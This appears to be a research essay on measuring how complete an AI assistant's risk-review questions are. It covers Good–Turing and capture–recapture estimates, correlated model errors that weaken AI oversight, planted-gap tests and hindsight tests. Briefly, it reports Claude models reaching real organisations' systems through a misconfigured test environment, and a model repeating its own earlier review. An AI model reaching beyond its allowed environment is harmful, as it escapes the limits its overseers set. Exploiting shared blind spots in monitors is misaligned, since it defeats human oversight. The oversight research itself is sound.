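The best-known statistical method is the Good–Turing estimate. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during the Second World War, when they were breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher and needed the probability of events they had never seen. The method estimates that probability as the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations.

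Suppose an overseer runs an assistant in 200 separate sessions, takes one question at random from each and sorts the questions into kinds. If 14 of the 200 questions are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next session will produce a new kind is about 14/200, or 7%. This is because any of the 200 questions could have come last, and it would then have been new only if the sample contained no other question of its kind, which is true of 14 of them.

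The 7% is the chance that the next question will be of a new kind, not the number of kinds still missing. It could come from one fairly common kind of question or from thousands of very rare ones. To estimate the number, ecologists also count the kinds they have seen exactly twice. If there were seven, the formula in Böhme (2018), *Assurance in Software Testing*, would give 14² / (2 × 7), or 14 kinds still unseen. This estimate is best treated as a minimum, because a sample holds almost no information about much rarer kinds.

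Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, propose the Good–Turing estimate as a cautious guide to whether software is ready for release. They tested it on simulated programs with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 reports, the estimated chance that the next user would meet an unreported bug averaged 29.3%, and the true chance averaged 27.7%. The estimate was cautious only on average, and in 47% of the simulated samples it was below the true figure.

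They also point out that what the estimate means depends on who does the sampling. If users supply the reports, it applies to what the next user will encounter. In the overseer's case, the 7% applies to the next session with the same assistant and instructions, so questions that this assistant would never ask don't affect it.

The method also needs the repeats. If the assistant merges duplicates and returns a list of 200 different questions, every kind appears once and the estimate is 100%, whatever the true figure. Someone also has to decide which questions count as the same kind. An overseer who files everything about outside companies under "suppliers" will get a lower estimate than one who separates test environments from feedback platforms.

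### Software testing as a search for species

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these methods to fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each input is like an animal that an ecologist has caught, and the program's behaviour, such as the path it takes through its code, is like the animal's species. The tester can estimate the chance that the next input will produce a new behaviour, or "species". If the tester has seen no crashes, a crash would be a new species, so the chance that the next input causes one is no higher than the chance of any new behaviour.

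In a roadmap for software testing, Böhme warns that such figures cover only errors that the testing tool can reach and recognise. If a phone app fails only when the battery is low, and the tool can't simulate a low battery, the tool could run for a year without finding that failure, while the estimate fell almost to zero. An assistant that has only the documents about a model's behaviour has the same limitation with questions about the contractors who use the model.

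The estimate also assumes that draws are independent and that the chance of drawing each kind stays the same. Adaptive search breaks both assumptions. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and vary them, so what they try next depends on what they have already found. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) point out in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the chance of finding a particular error rises during such a search.

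In his original study, Böhme ran an adaptive fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months of computing time and found fairly little bias. But Lee and Böhme report in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that a tester who waited for the Good–Turing estimate to fall below a set level would spend seven times as long as one using their improved estimator. This error wastes the tester's time but doesn't give false reassurance.

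With an AI assistant, the estimate could be too high or too low. If the overseer keeps asking for questions the assistant has not yet raised, nearly every question will be new and the estimate will stay close to 100%. If the assistant pursues one promising subject, such as how training affected a model's reasoning, its questions will start to repeat and the estimate will fall, even if the assistant has asked nothing about the test environments.

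This creates a conflict, because models often do better when they can ask, see the answer and ask again. The overseer can use independent sessions with fixed instructions for the estimate and let the assistant adapt in other sessions.

### What two overlapping lists reveal

Capture–recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two samples. An ecologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A later catch of 80 includes 20 marked fish. Since a quarter of the second catch has marks, the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of the total, which makes 400 fish. The general formula is:

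Estimated total = (number in first sample × number in second sample) / number in both

Software inspectors have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s, treating the defects each inspector finds as a catch. The method works if finding an item on one list doesn't change the chance that it is on the other. Reviewers who share a blind spot violate that condition.

Suppose a system has 40 real issues, and neither reviewer can see 15 of them. One reviewer finds 20 of the other 25 issues, the second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. Together the reviewers have found 23 different issues, so they would estimate that 2 remain, when the actual number is 17. They would put their coverage at 92%, but it is 57.5%.

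Both reviewers were careful. The first found 80% of the visible issues, the second found 60%, and their overlap is exactly what we would expect by chance, so the formula correctly gives 25 visible issues. But the two lists would look the same if those 25 were the only issues.

Worthless items, by contrast, raise the estimate, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains. If the second reviewer had also listed 10 imaginary issues, the estimate would have been 20 × 25 / 12, or about 42. That is close to the true total of 40, but only because two large errors cancel out. Somebody therefore has to check the items before the calculation.

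Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture–recapture where the true total was known. The experiment replayed recorded work by AI agents, roughly 330 actions in each run, while the components that forwarded two activity logs were shut down and restarted. A third record showed the final state of the system, including any messages it had sent. In the main analysis, an estimate that used all three records gave a 95% interval containing the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. (Theodoro set aside another 23 runs because of problems with the recordings.)

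With only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was about 54 actions too low on average. Both logs had lost the same actions in the same shutdown, so they agreed because they had failed in the same way. The final state was useful because a shutdown did not affect it, although it missed actions that an agent had later undone.

Even with three records, the estimate can be wrong without any warning. In one simulation, Theodoro made the logs a fifth more likely to lose the kinds of action that the final state could not show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, though it was barely wider than before. Theodoro concludes that finding out whether the method will work requires examining how each record is made. For a risk review, this means asking what could cause every reviewer to miss the same thing, such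 as having all read the same summary.

### How often models miss the same things

An overseer could use several AI models as separate reviewers if they failed independently, but the measurements so far are discouraging. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 130 models on two multiple-choice tests, adjusting for how often accurate models agree just because both are right. Among models from different developers, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after adjusting for accuracy.

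Later studies found similar patterns on other tasks:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.
- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were worth only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.
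- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured forecasting errors on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. The average for pairs of three leading companies' models was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for pairs of people.

Using models from different families may not help much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested whether pairs of models accepted the same false claims, judging what each model accepted from its internal activity. With one method of judging this, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

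Their formula shows why. If two reviewers each miss a share *p* of the questions, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is:

Both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose two models each miss 30% of the questions that matter. They would both miss 9% if their misses were independent, about 17% with a correlation of 0.36, and about 14% with a correlation of 0.26. If the correlation stayed at 0.36 but each model missed only 20%, they would both miss about 10%. In this example, choosing better models helps more than choosing less similar ones.

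These studies tested models on answering or judging, and models may differ more in the questions they generate. Shared errors also harm a vote more than a pooled list. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

The closest evidence on lists comes from *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), in which 24 combinations of model and software each reviewed the same code twice. Together they found 265 confirmed security flaws. The best combination found 160 of these (60%) in its two runs, and 38 were found by only one combination. Pooling the lists therefore helped a great deal, but the study's final list also contained 65 confirmed security flaws and ordinary bugs that none of the 48 runs had found.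 Agreement among many models is poor evidence that a list is complete, even when each model adds something to it.

A different kind of reviewer may add more than another model. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a conventional code scanner, reports that AI agents and the scanner caught different flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 found all the scanner's examples of several kinds of flaw but only 8% of those involving resource limits. The comparison favours the scanner, because its findings served as the answer key. The general idea is still sound, and a risk review might add an engineer who inspects the equipment or a record of users' complaints.

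### Planting gaps

Researchers can measure how much an assistant notices by removing items from a thorough review and asking it what is missing. AuditBench did something similar by planting unwanted behaviours in models.

Suppose researchers plant 20 gaps by removing items, and the assistant notices 12 of them, or 60%. It also notices 30 real gaps. If it notices real gaps as often as planted ones, those 30 are 60% of the total, so there were 50 real gaps and 20 remain. Even if this assumption holds, the estimate is very uncertain, because with only 20 planted gaps the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. That would leave between 8 and 47 real gaps.

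The assumption is probably wrong, because the gaps researchers create by removing items may be easier to notice than real ones. Somebody had already thought of each removed item, whereas everyone who worked on the document missed the real gaps. If the assistant noticed only 30% of the real gaps, the 30 it found would imply a total of 100, with 70 still to find.

Deleting a section from a report also leaves traces in the rest of it. If researchers delete the section on contractors, the budget may still mention the contractors' platforms, and the conclusion may refer to a risk that the report no longer describes. An assistant can notice the mismatch without understanding the danger. When people never thought of the platforms, the report contains no such mismatch. The assistant may also have seen the complete report in training if it was public.

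Planting one gap at a time also makes the test too easy. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the model Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws in C programs when each file had one, but 39% when each had nine. *MultiVulnBench* describes the same pattern across 20,000 files. The Qwen model dates from 2024, and newer ones may keep searching for longer. Planting several gaps together would still be sensible, since a real review is unlikely to have just one.

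Researchers can make planted gaps more realistic by copying omissions that reviewers corrected in real drafts. They should also remove every trace of the omitted item and have someone who doesn't know about the test look for leftover clues. Even then, the share of planted gaps an assistant finds is best treated as an upper limit on the share of real gaps it would find, because an assistant that finds every planted gap may still miss the ones nobody knew how to plant. An assistant that misses most planted gaps will probably miss most real ones too.

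### Going back to before an incident

A hindsight test uses an important question that people actually missed, not one made up for the test. Researchers give the assistant only what was known before an incident and see whether it raises that question.

Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity tests would make a good case. A misconfigured environment in those tests let Claude models reach real organisations' systems. The researchers would assemble the test plan, the outside supplier's description of the environment, the instructions for the models and any safety checks from before the first break-in. The assistant would then list questions for the person approving the tests.

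The researchers should decide what counts as success before they see the list of questions. "Is the environment secure?" is too vague to count, because the person in charge could answer yes without looking. "Has anyone tried to reach an outside website from inside the test environment?" would probably have led to the fault. The question's position in the list also matters, because an overseer with time for ten questions won't reach the eightieth.

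The choice of documents can give the answer away. If the assistant receives nothing but three pages about the network, it has a strong hint. It should get everything the approver had, including the parts that turned out not to matter. The researchers should also include similar tests that went well. Otherwise an assistant that raises every standard worry about every project would get a perfect score.

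Cybersecurity engineers should take the same test. If most of them include the question when they see the documents, the assistant's success shows only that it could have reminded people of the question.

The biggest technical problem is leakage, where a model has already learned about the incident in training. A model trained on news from August 2026 might ask about internet access because it has read about the break-ins. This weakness is common in such tests. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026), which tests automated assessments of software flaws, acknowledges that some of the flaws in its test were published before its models' training data ended.

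Researchers can reduce leakage by choosing a model whose training data end before the first public report. For Anthropic's own models, they would also have to check that the training data don't include internal documents and transcripts from the break-ins. The assistant must not be able to search the web or company files, because Mythos Preview once found its own earlier review and largely repeated it. Changing the names in the documents helps a little, but a model could still recognise the story.

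They can also look for signs of leakage afterwards. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* removed 154 of its 568 forecasting questions because of possible leaks and found almost the same correlation between models' errors in the rest. A similar check for hindsight tests would compare the assistant's success on incidents before and after its training cutoff. A sharp drop would suggest that it had remembered the earlier incidents instead of reasoning about them, although the later incidents might also be harder.

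Researchers cannot calculate a success rate from one incident, so they need a collection of them. *HoF-Bench* (2026) is one such collection for software. It tested whether ten less advanced models could find real vulnerabilities that AI systems had already discovered. Of these vulnerabilities, 21 were found by every model and 11 by none. If the ten models were the reviewers in a capture–recapture study, those 11 would be invisible issues, like the 15 in the worked example.

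Collections of AI incidents are less representative. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which may favour the events that attract the most publicity over the most likely or harmful ones. Past incidents may also differ from future ones. A good score therefore shows that an assistant can anticipate the kinds of failure that people have noticed and reported.

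Researchers can avoid leakage completely by having an assistant write questions for reviews that are happening now and an independent body keep a dated copy. When something goes wrong later, they can check whether the assistant had asked about it. The drawback is that this takes time, and the assistant may be several generations old before enough incidents have occurred.

### Consequences and reviewers' time

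All these methods can give a trivial question the same weight as a vital one. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that their estimate counts a crash on the sign-in screen the same as a cosmetic glitch if the same number of users encounter each. An assistant could therefore raise 95% of the missing questions and still omit the only one that would have prevented a disaster.

Weighting the questions can change which assistant looks best. In the 24-way comparison of code reviews, GLM-5.3 found the most security flaws, 121 per run on average, while GPT-5.6 Luna found the most flaws rated critical or high, 60.5 compared with 57. But models assigned those ratings, which the software's maintainers said were usually too high. For a risk review, people who understand the consequences should set the weights, preferably without knowing who asked each question.

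Useless questions mainly waste people's time. In the same comparison, running the models cost from about one cent to $2.90 per confirmed flaw, not counting the work of checking the reports. MiniMax-M3 reported about 70 real flaws and 37 false or unconfirmed ones per run, while a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro reported 50 real flaws and about 3 false or unconfirmed ones. If each false or unconfirmed report took an hour to dismiss, getting MiniMax-M3's 20 additional real flaws would take about 34 extra hours. That time would be well spent if one of those flaws would let an attacker take over the system, but not if they are all minor.

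Asking the assistant to remove its own weak suggestions saves time but loses some good ones. In that study, the models reconsidered their reports before submitting them, and later checks found that 680 of the 1,232 reports they explicitly rejected were valid. Many of these duplicated reports the models had kept, so the loss was smaller, about 10% of the confirmed flaws and bugs they had found.

A useful measure is the value of the good questions minus the loss from handling the whole list. In the two-flaw example, asking about flaw B improved the expected result by 12 for a reviewer who would otherwise have approved the system. If dismissing a useless question lowers the expected result by 0.5, then 24 useless questions cancel out that gain. The loss per question may rise with the length of the list, because tired reviewers pay less attention and have less time for their own search.

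### A trial of the whole claim

A convincing trial would use real reviews in which nobody yet knows the answers. Researchers could recruit 30 organisations that are about to decide whether to deploy an AI system, and assign nine qualified reviewers to each. The trial would proceed as follows:

1. Every reviewer reads the same documents and writes their own questions. The researchers keep a dated copy.
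2. All the reviewers receive category names, a warning that their lists are incomplete, and the best existing checklist. At random, three of the nine also receive a list from another expert, and three receive a list of the same length from an AI assistant. Neither the expert nor the assistant has seen the reviewers' questions.
3. Everyone has the same number of hours to revise their questions and pursue the ones they choose. They record the time they spend on each, then recommend approving, changing or stopping the system.
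4. A panel of specialists receives all the questions in random order, rewritten in a uniform style. Without knowing where any question came from, they merge duplicates and judge whether a possible answer would change the decision and how serious the consequences would be.
5. Investigators look for the answers to all the questions the panel considers relevant, and to a random sample of the rest in case the panel has overlooked their importance.

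The main result would be the number of decision-relevant questions each reviewer pursued that were on neither their first list nor the checklist. The researchers would also report this number weighted by consequence, and the hours reviewers spent on questions that produced nothing useful.

With 90 reviewers in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of half a question per person, if individual results typically varied by about 1.2 questions around the average. A smaller trial could miss a worthwhile benefit.

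The comparison with the human expert matters because any second list might help. If both lists help equally, the assistant's advantage is that it is cheaper and available to organisations that can't find another expert. If the panel rates many of the assistant's questions highly but reviewers ignore them, this would support Wentworth's argument that people can't recognise the questions they most need. If reviewers pursue those questions and make better decisions, this would be strong evidence against that argument, at least for systems that the panel can still understand.

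The panel can only judge questions that somebody asked, so the researchers should follow every deployed system for at least a year. For each serious surprise, they would check whether a question about it appeared on a reviewer's first list, the checklist, the expert's list or the assistant's. Surprises missing from all four would be direct evidence of shared blind spots, and the researchers could use them as hindsight tests for the next assistant.
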